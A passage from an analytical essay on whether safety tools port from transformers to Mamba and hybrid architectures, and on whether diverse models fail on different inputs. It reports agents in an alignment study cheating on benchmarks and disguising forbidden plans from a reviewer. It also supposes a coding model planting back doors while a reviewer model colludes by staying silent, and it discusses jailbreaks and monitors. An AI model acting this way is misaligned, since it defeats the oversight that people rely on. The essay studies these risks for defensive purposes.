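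All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a more convincing sign of a common flaw. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar preference training and the transformer design as possible causes, but doesn't test them.

Other comparisons also leave the cause unclear. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models' successes and failures on 500 everyday calculations correlated at 0.38 to 0.65, so their failures overlapped only in part. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that models from four companies had very similar biases about the world's writing systems, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 for one type of error. The paper attributes the similarity to the web text that all four learned from. That is plausible, but commercial models also share much of their basic design and later training.

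### Pythia and Mamba on the same text

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to hold the training data fixed. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six small models of each of three architectures, Pythia, Mamba and RWKV, with different random seeds but on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 of 4,000 training steps, the probabilities that any two models assigned to words in new sentences correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures.

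This shows that the models make similar predictions, but it doesn't measure their errors. Most of the variation in those probabilities comes from simple factors such as how common a word is and which words usually precede it. Two models could agree on these and still fail on different questions.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) come closest to a direct test in *From Architecture to Output*. They compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size trained on the same dataset with the same tokenizer. Each model read a short text containing one false statement (for example, that Sydney is the capital of Australia) and then answered a question about that fact. With 111 facts, three positions for the false statement and two text lengths, there were 666 items per model. The table leaves out the smallest pair because those models often couldn't find the statement in the text.

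| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeats the falsehood | Mamba repeats it | Both repeat it | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 418 | 414 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 540 | 531 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 186 | 181 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 560 | 552 |

The last column shows how many joint failures we would expect if the models failed independently, given their individual counts. For the largest pair, it is 650 × 566 / 666. The observed joint failures are only slightly higher, but this is little evidence of independence, because Pythia repeats the falsehood on at least 97% of items, which leaves hardly any room for a correlation to appear.

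A more useful measure is how often Mamba avoids the falsehood when Pythia repeats it, which is 35%, 17%, 71% and 14% of the time, from the smallest pair in the table to the largest. A backup would be very valuable if it caught 71% of failures, but only a modest help if it caught 14%. The figures show no trend with model size, and each is based on only one training run, so chance differences between runs may explain some of the variation.

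Sadi and colleagues also tested four transformers from other developers, three Qwen2.5 models and SmolLM2. In the longer texts, all four repeated the falsehood at least 98.8% of the time. They failed in the same way as Pythia despite having different training data, whereas Mamba, which was trained on Pythia's data, often behaved differently. Architecture therefore seems to matter more than data for this failure. This is the best evidence so far that a second architecture could catch errors that a second transformer would miss.

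However, before each question, the models saw two worked examples that included an instruction to answer only from the text. A model that repeats the false statement is arguably following that instruction, and one that answers "Canberra" is ignoring it. Which response counts as a failure depends on the use, because a model has to trust the text when it reads a new contract, but doing so is dangerous when it reads a poisoned web page.

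Mamba's tendency makes it less accurate when the text is right. The researchers also planted true statements and looked at the facts each model had not already known. In the longer texts, the 410-million-parameter Pythia gave the correct answer for 68 of 70 such facts, and the 370-million-parameter Mamba for 43 of 57. Pythia therefore fails mostly when the text is wrong, while Mamba fails more often than Pythia when the text is right and the fact is new to it. Over a mixture of such questions, the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula could be negative, as with the reactor programs.

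The difference also depends on the length of the text. The largest Mamba repeated the falsehood in 94% of the 9-line texts and 76% of the 31-line ones. In a pilot with fewer facts and only short texts, both it and Pythia repeated every falsehood. Part of Mamba's apparent resistance may be weaker recall of the text.

In the same study, the two largest models each got 3 of 200 obscure factual questions right, and both gave wrong answers to the same 182. Pythia gave wrong answers to 187 questions and Mamba to 195, so chance alone predicts an overlap of 182.3. When both models fail at nearly everything, a test can't show whether their failures are related.

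Other known differences mostly favour the transformer. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) found that 8-billion-parameter Mamba models matched or beat transformers on standard tasks, but lagged on copying text and on MMLU, a broad exam. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) cites several studies in which Mamba does worse on long texts. On such inputs, a transformer could back up a Mamba model, but the reverse would be little use.

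The models that Michaelov and colleagues trained would allow a cleaner test. With six seeds per architecture, one could estimate θ for each question as the share of seeds that get it wrong, then compare the covariance between Pythia and Mamba with the variance within each. The models are too small to test refusals, but they could answer simple questions about grammar and common facts.

### If the tools port, do the flaws?

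Safety tools transfer to new architectures largely because the models learn similar representations. Mamba's features match Pythia's with an average correlation of 0.74, and a fitted rotation can map a refusal direction from one architecture to another. This similarity could also make the models' failures less independent. If two models represent refusal in corresponding ways, an attack that suppresses it in one may well suppress it in the other. Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest that similar internal representations might explain the shared errors they found.

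The jailbreak that Bosco and Srinivasan used to test their defence succeeded 98% of the time on both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral, but only 25% of the time on Llama. If Falcon-Mamba and Mistral received the same prompts, both failed on at least 96% of them. Against this jailbreak, Llama would have been a far better backup for Mistral than Falcon-Mamba, even though Llama has the same type of architecture as Mistral.

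Similar representations don't guarantee similar answers, though. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 models and compared their activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). This score, which has a maximum of 1, is high when problems that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. The average score between models was 0.875 in the layers before a model's activations revealed whether it would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. Pairs of models also scored slightly higher on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906).

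Some of this similarity doesn't come from training. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on the same measure, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. All 16 models are transformers, so we can't tell from this study how recurrent models would compare. The study does show that a high similarity score is poor evidence that two models will make the same mistakes.

The Sydney example suggests how two models could share features but fail differently. Suppose both models have a feature for "the text says Sydney" and another, from memory, for "the capital is Canberra", each active at strength 1. The first model multiplies the Sydney feature by 0.8 and the Canberra feature by 0.2, and the second does the reverse. A sparse autoencoder would find the same features in both models, and a probe for either feature could transfer from one model to the other. But the first model would answer "Sydney"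 and the second "Canberra".

On the other hand, if neither model ever learned that Canberra is the capital, no way of weighing the evidence would lead either one to the right answer. Gaps and errors in the training data, such as a false belief common on the web, should therefore affect every architecture that learns from that data. Failures that depend on how a model stores, retrieves or weighs information, such as forgetting a system prompt, are more likely to differ between architectures.

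Older work on image recognition supports the view that training data matters. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers with a standard model and counted the images that only one of the two got right. The main comparison used models of similar accuracy. The count was lowest when only the random seed differed, and progressively higher for different training settings, architectures and training objectives, in that order. It was highest for models trained on a different dataset, although the most divergent of these tended to have a different objective too.

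The standard model was right on 76.5% of images, and a very differently trained one was right on 75.5%. Combining their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%. Changing the architecture also helped in these experiments, but less than changing the training data.

Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for safety failures in language models, where preference training would be another variable. There are hints that this training matters a lot. Alibaba's two Qwen3-Next models, for instance, share a base and an architecture but differ widely in how well they resist attacks. If two developers used the same preference data, one on a transformer and the other on a recurrent model, both models could easily learn the same gaps in what to refuse.

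Ported tools could also create joint failures. Suppose a developer trains a harm probe on a transformer and moves it to a recurrent model to save on labelling. The two models may make different mistakes, but both probes depend on the same labelled examples. If those examples contain no requests for help with a new type of fraud, both probes could miss such requests. The developer could reduce this risk by training the second probe on separately collected examples, but would then save less on labelling.

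## Does spreading effort across architectures slow safety research?

Collecting separate labels for a second probe is a small example of a wider problem. Safety researchers, computing power and shared software are all limited, and every architecture needs its own code, calibration and people with experience of it. The dilution argument is that a field that spreads itself over four architectures might end up with four shallow toolkits instead of one good one.

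The argument that spreading effort across architectures slows safety research has a sound premise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, so time spent on one direction is unavailable for others.

When researchers concentrate on one subject, they also check each other's work. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of networks trained on group operations (a generalisation of arithmetic such as adding hours on a clock). One team explained how these networks work in 2023. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered an alternative, and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both and built a broader account. If each team had studied a different kind of network, the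 2023 explanation might have gone unchallenged.

### Discovering a tool and porting it

How much a new architecture costs depends on which parts of the work researchers have to repeat. Suppose a tool takes D hours to discover, P hours to set up on each architecture and F hours to fit to each individual model. For a architectures and m models, the total is

cost = D + aP + mF

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that D is 1,000 hours, P is 100 and F is 20, and there are ten models to cover. If all ten share an architecture, the total is 1,300 hours. If they are split between two architectures, it is 1,400, or 8% more. But if the tool can't be ported and someone has to discover a replacement from scratch, D counts twice and the total is 2,400, or 85% more. So dilution is only serious if porting takes many hours or discovery has to be repeated.

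Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders (relatives of the SAE that follow features across layers) on a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours. A lab has to repeat this training whenever it moves to a new model, even if both models are transformers, so the compute required shouldn't be attributed to architectural diversity.

For most of the tools covered so far, P looks small. Probes, steering vectors and preference training needed few changes on recurrent models, though researchers still have to find a workable steering strength for each model. The main exception is the recurrent state, which required new tools because those built for the residual stream miss much of what it holds. WriteSAE shows that even a new tool may work on one recurrent model and fail on a larger one from the same family.

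Time spent on porting could also go to work other than transformer interpretability. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone planning a large investment in interpretability first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the money. Behavioural tests run on any architecture without changes, so a team with a new hybrid and little time may do better to spend a week on a long-document refusal test than on porting an SAE.

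### Is the first language model the hard part?

Some interpretability researchers aren't worried about methods that only work on transformers. They point out that nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that produces fluent English, and nobody knows how even GPT-2 does it. They argue that working this out for the first time should be much harder than working it out again for another architecture.

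They think D in the formula is enormous and that the field incurs it only once. If so, it makes sense to concentrate on one architecture until someone succeeds, and to work on the others afterwards.

There is some evidence that understanding one architecture first helps researchers study others. Wang and colleagues already knew what an induction circuit looks like in a transformer when they looked for one in Mamba, and they found a similar circuit that writes its information one token late. Without the transformer result, they would hardly have known what to search for. But full understanding of even one language model may be many years away, and companies already run hybrids at scale. Safety teams need partial tools for those models now, whichever architecture would be best to understand first.

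Others value architecture-independent methods because porting a method to a new architecture also tests it. If different networks trained on the same data learn similar algorithms, a method that works on all of them is more likely to be finding the learned algorithm and less likely to be picking up a quirk of the transformer. On this view, some of the effort spent on porting should count as discovery.

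This test is reasonable but weak, because an SAE can produce plausible features even on an untrained GPT-2, as Gerasimov and colleagues found. The result would be more convincing if the method worked on trained networks of several architectures and failed on untrained ones.

Another suggestion is that the field needs only one interpretable model at each level of capability. Researchers would need to understand some model as capable as GPT-4, but not necessarily GPT-4 itself. Effort would not be diluted, since everyone could work on the chosen model. However, this only helps if developers and users adopt that model. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and the existence of a well-understood transformer of equal ability doesn't make K3 safer for the people who run it.

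The opposite worry is that language models may not be the kind of AI that eventually becomes most dangerous. If so, a toolkit closely tied to them is worth less than it seems. One counterargument is that most alignment research would transfer even to AI trained in quite different ways, such as systems that learn mainly by updating a memory bank or that rely on symbolic reasoning.

Tests that look only at behaviour would run unchanged on a new architecture. Methods that break a network's activity into a few active parts should work too, because any capable system needs only a little of its knowledge for a given task. Many experiments would also be easy to repeat once someone has worked out how to set them up. For example, researchers have trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked other teams to uncover it, and they could do the same with any AI they can train.

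That case has two main exceptions, both raised in the discussion of evaluations. A system may have no visible reasoning to study, or it may generalise differently, so old test scores no longer predict its behaviour.

The argument rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments, but it covers a much wider gap than the one between a transformer and Mamba, which learn from the same text by the same training method. If it is even roughly right, porting to Mamba should be comparatively easy.

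On another view, advanced AI will combine perhaps five basic kinds of network block with classical algorithms and outside tools such as theorem provers. The transformer block would remain one of the parts because people have invested so much in it, and work on it would stay useful. But knowing that each part is safe wouldn't be enough to show that the whole system is.

Researchers who want to understand a hybrid model already have to spread their effort over two mechanisms, even if they would rather concentrate it. In experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, the attention cache held a fact while the recurrent state determined the language of the answer. A team that studied only one of these mechanisms would have missed the other's role.

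In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) want researchers to test their work on a broader range of models. They distinguish between whether a method transfers and whether a conclusion does. For instance, the method of computing a refusal direction transfers to Mamba, but that doesn't show that a single direction controls refusal there as strongly as in Llama. Because most research looks only at transformers, they argue, researchers can't tell which findings are specific to that architecture.

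Work on a second architecture can also improve knowledge of the first. Bosco and Srinivasan compared places to estimate a refusal direction and found that using a layer's own output worked much better than using the residual stream in Mamba. It also worked better in Mistral, a transformer, so the result is useful even to someone who only wants to steer transformers.

### What the software shows

Direct measurements of how much architectural diversity slows safety research are hard to find, and nobody seems to have published a count of safety papers by architecture. Sharkey and colleagues say that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research has covered three model families, which are convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. Sunku Mohan and colleagues describe the interpretability of state-space models as relatively underexplored.

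Most open models are available through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which gives each model family its own code. According to *nnterp* (2025), every architecture in the library has its own naming conventions and internal structure. Even researchers who study only transformers may therefore find that a script for reading activations from one model does not run on another.

TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, originally rewrote every supported model in a single common form so that researchers could write an analysis once and run it on all of them. But according to a funding request on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects, each new model took a lot of reimplementation and checking. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), who maintains the library, calls this its biggest pain point and says that support for new models lagged behind the field.

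Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps each model's original code and adds an adapter that maps its parts to standard names. The library grew from roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0 to 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Larson counts each software class as an architecture, and most are transformer variants. The release also includes two Mamba architectures and several hybrids, but Larson describes these as rough proofs of concept and lists fuller support as a goal for the following year.

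Mamba first appeared in December 2023, and this library took more than two years to add even preliminary support for it. Paulo and colleagues had steering vectors, probes and the tuned lens running on Mamba by April 2024, so a motivated team could port several tools within about four months. The library's delay probably has as much to do with low demand and few maintainers as with technical difficulty.

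Delays like this still matter because, without a shared library, each team writes its own code, and people who can't will study a transformer instead. Smaller projects have started to fill the gap, though they cover little so far. For example, *hybridlens* (hinanohart, 2026) offers SAE tools for hybrids, but its first version supports only Jamba and Zamba2 and comes with no trained SAEs.

Even if the field kept to transformers, researchers would still need to port their safety methods. Many transformers now use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. Barez and colleagues explain that this complicates activation patching, the standard way to test what an activation does. When a researcher transplants an activation, routers in later layers may send tokens to different experts. The output then changes partly because of the activation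 and partly because of the rerouting, and the two effects are hard to separate. Layers with 256 or more experts also create far more possible paths to search.

New models arrive quickly, too. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists five additions between 4 and 11 November 2026, including the hybrid Kimi K3.1 Pro. Not every new model has a new design, but a library that needs weeks of work for each one will fall behind even if none are recurrent.

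### Can AI agents do the porting?

Much of this work is routine programming, which AI agents now do well and cheaply. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) say in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool often takes only a few dollars and a good prompt. In April, Larson was working on a tool that would use Claude to draft adapters for new architectures.

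By July, TransformerLens contributors had used Claude Fable 5 to write more than 30 adapters in one sweep, including adapters for Falcon-Mamba and three families of hybrids. The same update removed 49 architectures from the library's list of unsupported designs and added 19 new ones, shrinking the list from 514 to 484. At least for loading models, then, agents can add support for architectures faster than the field produces new ones.

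But an adapter is only the first step in a port. The OLMo Hybrid adapter treats each recurrent layer as a closed unit, so a researcher can run the model but can't access the individual steps of the memory update, where new tools are most needed. Contributors also couldn't fully test many of the largest models because they lacked the hardware.

An adapter can also pass a small test and still be wrong. The adapter for Trinity, a mixture-of-experts transformer, passed its checks on a tiny model with random weights. But when the contributors ran it on a real model with 6 billion parameters, one of the library's standard simplifications raised the loss from 2.34 to 10.87. Without the larger test, someone could have published findings about a broken copy of Trinity.

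Agents can also do some of the discovery. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one alignment failure at a time, such as sycophancy, deception or compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and saw its scores on several safety benchmarks. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

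The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. Those ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

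An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, about as much as six and a half hours of a researcher's time, plus GPU time. At that price, a developer could repeat the whole search for every architecture. Harder problems cost more. In the study by Wen and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000 for 800 hours of research, which would still pay for only 120 hours of human time at the same $150 rate.

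Chen and colleagues' study includes something close to a test of porting, though that was not its purpose. For sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking, they trained Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach published in 2023, long before the model existed. When the team removed the literature review, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The team ran each condition only once, so the difference could be luck, but it suggests that older research, nearly all of it on transformers, was useful on a hybrid.

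These were training recipes, though, which need the least porting. The agents could also measure their success with benchmarks, and many tools have no equally good measure. Suppose an agent is porting an SAE to a recurrent state and is scored on how accurately the SAE reconstructs that state. WriteSAE's results on Qwen3.5-4B showed that an SAE can do well on that score and still fail when its atoms replace the model's own writes, so the agent could report success even though the tool is useless.

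Agents sometimes cheat as well. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In other cases, agents imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to fool the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. An AI monitor scanned every attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each flagged one in full. The team notes that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

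Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some alignment tasks are so hard to supervise that automated research on them will contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that isn't safe. Deciding whether an old test score still predicts the same behaviour on a new architecture seems to be such a task, since no benchmark gives the answer.

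People therefore still have to check the important ports, and their time is now most of the cost. If an agent ports a probe in 20 hours and a researcher spends four hours checking it, the agent costs $80 and the researcher $600. Checking can also be slow, because a single automated run may produce a couple of hundred proposed code changes in dense jargon. With ten architectures, the researcher has ten such ports to check for every tool, so some dilution remains even though agents make it much cheaper.

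Researchers can reduce the checking by training models to have a known behavior. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba and a transformer to make errors whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob", so they knew exactly what a working probe should find. Once someone has built such a pair of models, an agent can test every new port on them, and a reviewer can start with the ports that fail.

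## When is a second architecture worth weaker safety tools?

Even if AI agents do most of the porting, safety tools for a new architecture will probably lag behind transformer tools for some time. A developer who wants a second model may therefore have to choose between one that fails on different inputs than the first and one that researchers understand better.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. Model A is a transformer that fails half the time on a hard 1% of inputs and 0.5% of the time on the rest, or about 1% of the time overall. A second transformer, trained in much the same way, has the same failure rates and finds the same inputs hard. On any given input, the two models fail independently, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The chance that both fail is

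0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025

and nearly all of it comes from the hard inputs.

Now replace the second transformer with model B, which has a different architecture. B has the same overall failure rate, but it shares only half of its hard inputs with A. So 0.5% of inputs are hard for both models, 0.5% only for A, and 0.5% only for B. The chance that both fail is now

0.005 × 0.5² + 2 × 0.005 × (0.5 × 0.005) + 0.985 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0013

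The new architecture has halved joint failure, though it is still 13 times what full independence would give.

If weaker safety tools double B's failure rates, however, B fails on all of its hard inputs and 1% of the others. Joint failure then rises to 0.0026, which eliminates the gain. The break-even point is a 94% increase in B's failure rates.

The break-even point depends heavily on the overlap. If A and B shared three quarters of their hard inputs, B's failure rate could be only 32% higher before a second transformer became the better choice. If they shared 90%, it could be only 11% higher. As a rough rule, B's failure rate can rise by a factor of up to 1/s, where s is the fraction of hard inputs the models share and is at least half.

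A small loss in a tool's accuracy can double its failure rate. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful outputs on a transformer and 80% on the new architecture, twice as many get through. If it catches 50% and 40%, only 20% more get through. So as tools for transformers improve, a developer loses more by moving to an architecture where they work slightly less well. Real gaps can be much larger. The steering defence that Bosco and Srinivasan tested removed about 95% of one jailbreak's successes on Falcon-Mamba but only 42% in a small test on RWKV-6.

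### When one failure is enough

So far, harm has required both models to fail. If a single failure is enough, the risk is

P(at least one fails) = p_A + p_B − P(both fail)

and the minus sign reverses the effect of diversity. The table shows failures per million inputs in the same invented example.

| Second model | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Similar transformer | 2,500 | 17,400 |
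| Different architecture, equally good tools | 1,300 | 18,600 |
| Different architecture, weaker tools | 2,600 | 27,300 |

With equally good tools, the different architecture prevents 1,200 joint failures and adds 1,200 inputs on which at least one model fails. The total number of failures stays the same, but they are spread over more inputs, which is a slight disadvantage when one failure is enough to cause harm. Weaker tools matter far more in that case, because they raise the risk by 57% compared with two similar transformers.

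### Which deployments resemble each case

Harm most clearly requires two failures when one system checks another. GitHub's command-line coding tool includes a reviewer called Rubber Duck, which GitHub deliberately runs on a different model from the one doing the work. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude-based reviewer for sessions that use a GPT model. A bug gets through if the first model writes it and then either the reviewer misses it or the first model ignores the warning.

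Using one model to check another works less well when the two make the same errors. Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers, and it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

Backup systems work in a similar way. Bishop describes CANDU, a Canadian reactor design in which two different computers control separate shutdown mechanisms, so either one can stop the reactor. He also describes an Airbus design in which one computer monitors another. If the two disagree, both shut down and a different pair takes over.

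Two programs that stop when they disagree can be safer than three that vote. If each program has a 90% chance of having no faults, Bishop calculates that the pair is safe 99% of the time and the vote 97%. Similarly, if either of two monitors can stop an action, an attack gets through only if both miss it, but one false alarm is enough to block harmless work. A more diverse pair would therefore miss fewer attacks and block slightly more harmless work.

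A vote, or a router that picks one model for each question, also can't give the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 math problems and found that every model got 17 of the problems (5.2%) wrong. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only about 2.1%.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Suppose each of three models fails on half of all inputs, and each pair fails together on a quarter. There could be four equally common kinds of input, where no model fails on the first kind and a different pair fails on each of the other three. The three models then never all fail at once. But the pairwise figures would be the same if a different single model failed on each of three kinds and all three models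 failed on the fourth. All three would then fail together on a quarter of inputs. A developer with more than two models should therefore count the inputs on which all of them fail.

Some harms to society also occur only when every system fails. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, and an applicant was shut out only if every firm rejected them. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would be shut out. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, 75% would be. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% were shut out, so variety helped a great deal, but much less than independent rankings would have.

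In other deployments, one failure is enough to cause harm. Someone who wants help making a weapon can try every public model and needs only one to comply. If a company gives five agents access to the same customer database, an attacker has to trick only one of them into leaking it. Adding a less well understood architecture gives the attacker another target.

Naam argues that a world with many widely available AI models is more secure than one with a single dominant system, because the models can check each other. This argument is persuasive for harms that other systems can detect and stop in time, but less so for harms that are complete once one model has helped.

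A single deployment can belong to both cases. A second model that reviews code adds a check if it can only comment, but if it can also edit files and run commands, a malicious instruction hidden in the code has to fool only one of the two models. A developer who wants to use a new architecture with immature safety tools could therefore start by letting it review work without letting it act. This would provide most of the benefit of having models that fail differently, while adding few new ways for a single failure to cause harm.

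### Deliberate coordination

These formulas assume that, on a given input, a failure by one model doesn't make a failure by the other more likely. That is reasonable for accidental mistakes made separately, but not for models that coordinate on purpose. Suppose a coding model plants back doors, and a reviewer that would normally catch 90% of them recognises the plan and doesn't report any. Ten times as many get through, however different the two models' ordinary errors are. The models could also wait for inputs on which human oversight is weakest, so error rates measured on ordinary test questions would be a poor guide to the risk.

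In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion easier, including few systems, similar histories and objectives, free communication, and repeated decisions in which each system can observe the others. Collusion is harder with many different systems, restricted communication and single decisions. He argues that developers can arrange these last three conditions fairly easily, and often have practical reasons to do so anyway.

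Changing the architecture affects few of these conditions. A transformer and a recurrent model can learn from the same data, pursue the same objective and read each other's messages. Developers can do more by restricting communication, starting the reviewer with no memory of earlier cases, or rewarding it for finding problems. Some people who accept Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups still expect two superintelligent systems in an open-ended debate to collude. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences treats both collusion and correlated errors among evaluators as open research questions in its agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026).

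### Funding only transformer safety

A funder that wants to reduce these risks could put all its safety money into transformers. In the invented example, if better tools cut each model's failure rate by 28%, two similar transformers would fail together as rarely as A and B do with equally good tools. The chance that at least one fails would also drop, from 1.74% to 1.30%, whereas diversity slightly raises it.

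Software engineers had a related argument about whether to build several ordinary programs or one very good one. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several diverse programs were more reliable and cheaper in the long run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, replied that the answer depends on how the overlap in the programs' failures changes as the programs improve. They checked this against two of the experiments described earlier.

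In the missile experiment, dropping the nine worst programs more than doubled the advantage of a three-program vote over a single program, to a factor of 47. In the NASA experiment, which tested programs under six conditions, voting helped more when the programs were less reliable. It cut failures by factors of 12 and 64 in the two conditions where they were least reliable, and by only 2 to 5 in the other four. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to test how reliability affects the benefit of voting. Still, the results give a funder no general reason to assume that better models make a second model either more or less useful.

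The main objection to concentrating on transformers is that better tools may fix failures on easy inputs but not on hard ones. Suppose the tools halve both models' failure rates on the easy 99% of inputs in the example and change nothing on the hard 1%. Each model's overall failure rate then falls by a quarter, but joint failure falls by less than 1%. A lab could therefore report steady progress on every model while the chance that they all fail at once barely changes.

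Coefficient Giving comes fairly close to favouring concentration. In 2025, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, expecting to spend roughly $40 million over five months. The call included more transparent architectures but set a high bar for them. The funder warned that the topic had been more intellectually appealing than tractable and that it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals. It encouraged applicants considering several topics to choose another one. However, this part of the call was about designs that are easier to interpret, so it doesn't show the funder's view of diversity as protection against shared failures.

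### Funding new architectures alone

The German innovation agency SPRIND takes nearly the opposite approach. It is offering €125 million over two years for new architectures, training methods and other departures from current AI, and it excludes incremental improvements (*THE VISION*, 2026). The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* lists state-space models, diffusion language models and replacements for pretraining plus RLHF among the examples. SPRIND announced ten teams in July (*TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI*, 2026).

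SPRIND cites European competitiveness and dependence on foreign suppliers as its reasons. It doesn't mention shared AI failures as a motive, and its competition announcement includes no requirement to develop safety tools.

There is still a safety argument for this kind of funding. Researchers can't measure how a new architecture fails until someone has built a capable model with it. If companies keep improving the transformer because it is the least risky investment, public money may be the only way to get that model built. Early results could also show, at little cost, that a design fails on the same inputs as a transformer, in which case a safety funder can ignore it.

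The risk is that capable models arrive before the tools to oversee them. In the example, a new architecture that fails twice as often is no better as a backup than a second similar transformer, and it adds a lot of risk wherever a single failure is enough to cause harm. Replacing RLHF as well as the transformer would remove one of the methods that has been easiest to port.

Novelty can make a system worse. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for Britain's nuclear industry, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) imagine two teams building versions of a product that has an obvious right design. If a manager orders the second team to do something very different, its version will probably be less reliable. The pair may still be better overall, but only if the extra failures mostly occur where the first version works.

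### Making ported tools a condition

A funder could require teams that build new architectures to port safety tools to them. Littlewood and Strigini's report contains a good argument for this. They distinguish weaknesses that a developer can remove without losing anything valuable from weaknesses that come with a strength.

Their example is a system with one program in Pascal and another in C, a language that is less strict about mixing types of data. If stricter checks in C would only prevent mistakes, the developer should add them, even though this makes the two programs more alike. But strict checks might also make some routines harder to write, and those could be the routines that the Pascal programmers get wrong. Adding the checks to C could then remove the only advantage of having a second language.

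The lack of a harm probe looks fixable, but the difficulty of tracing a recurrent memory token by token may not be, because the same memory could be why the model fails on different inputs from a transformer.

In this example, porting the tools to B reduces joint failure when the tool gap is large. If B's failure rates are double A's, joint failure is 0.0026. Suppose porting brings B's rates down to A's, but shared blind spots in the tools raise the overlap in hard inputs from half to three quarters. Joint failure still falls to 0.0019. But if B's failure rates were only 20% higher than A's before porting, joint failure would start at 0.0016, and the same port would raise it to 0.0019. This is the main objection to the condition, though separately labelled examples would weaken it.

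A strict list of required tools would also favour designs that resemble the transformer, since existing tools fit those best. Coefficient Giving's call shows how a funder could avoid this. Applicants had to plan to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m and test whether it was easier to interpret. For a small change to the architecture, they could run an established interpretability method on the new model and on a conventional one. For a larger change, they could instead show that some behaviours were easier to explain, or that interpretability helped more with a practical task.

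A porting condition could work the same way. The funder could train the new model to misbehave in a known way and require the team to detect the misbehavior by any method. Schmidt Sciences asks a closely related question in its agenda, namely which interventions on what a model learns work across architectures, scales and training methods.

### Varying data and training within the transformer

Developers can also seek diversity within the transformer architecture by varying the training data, the preference training or both. The existing safety tools mostly still work on these models, so failures can become more independent without becoming more frequent. Littlewood and Strigini favour mixing methods when, as here, a developer has no reason to expect one to be more reliable than another.

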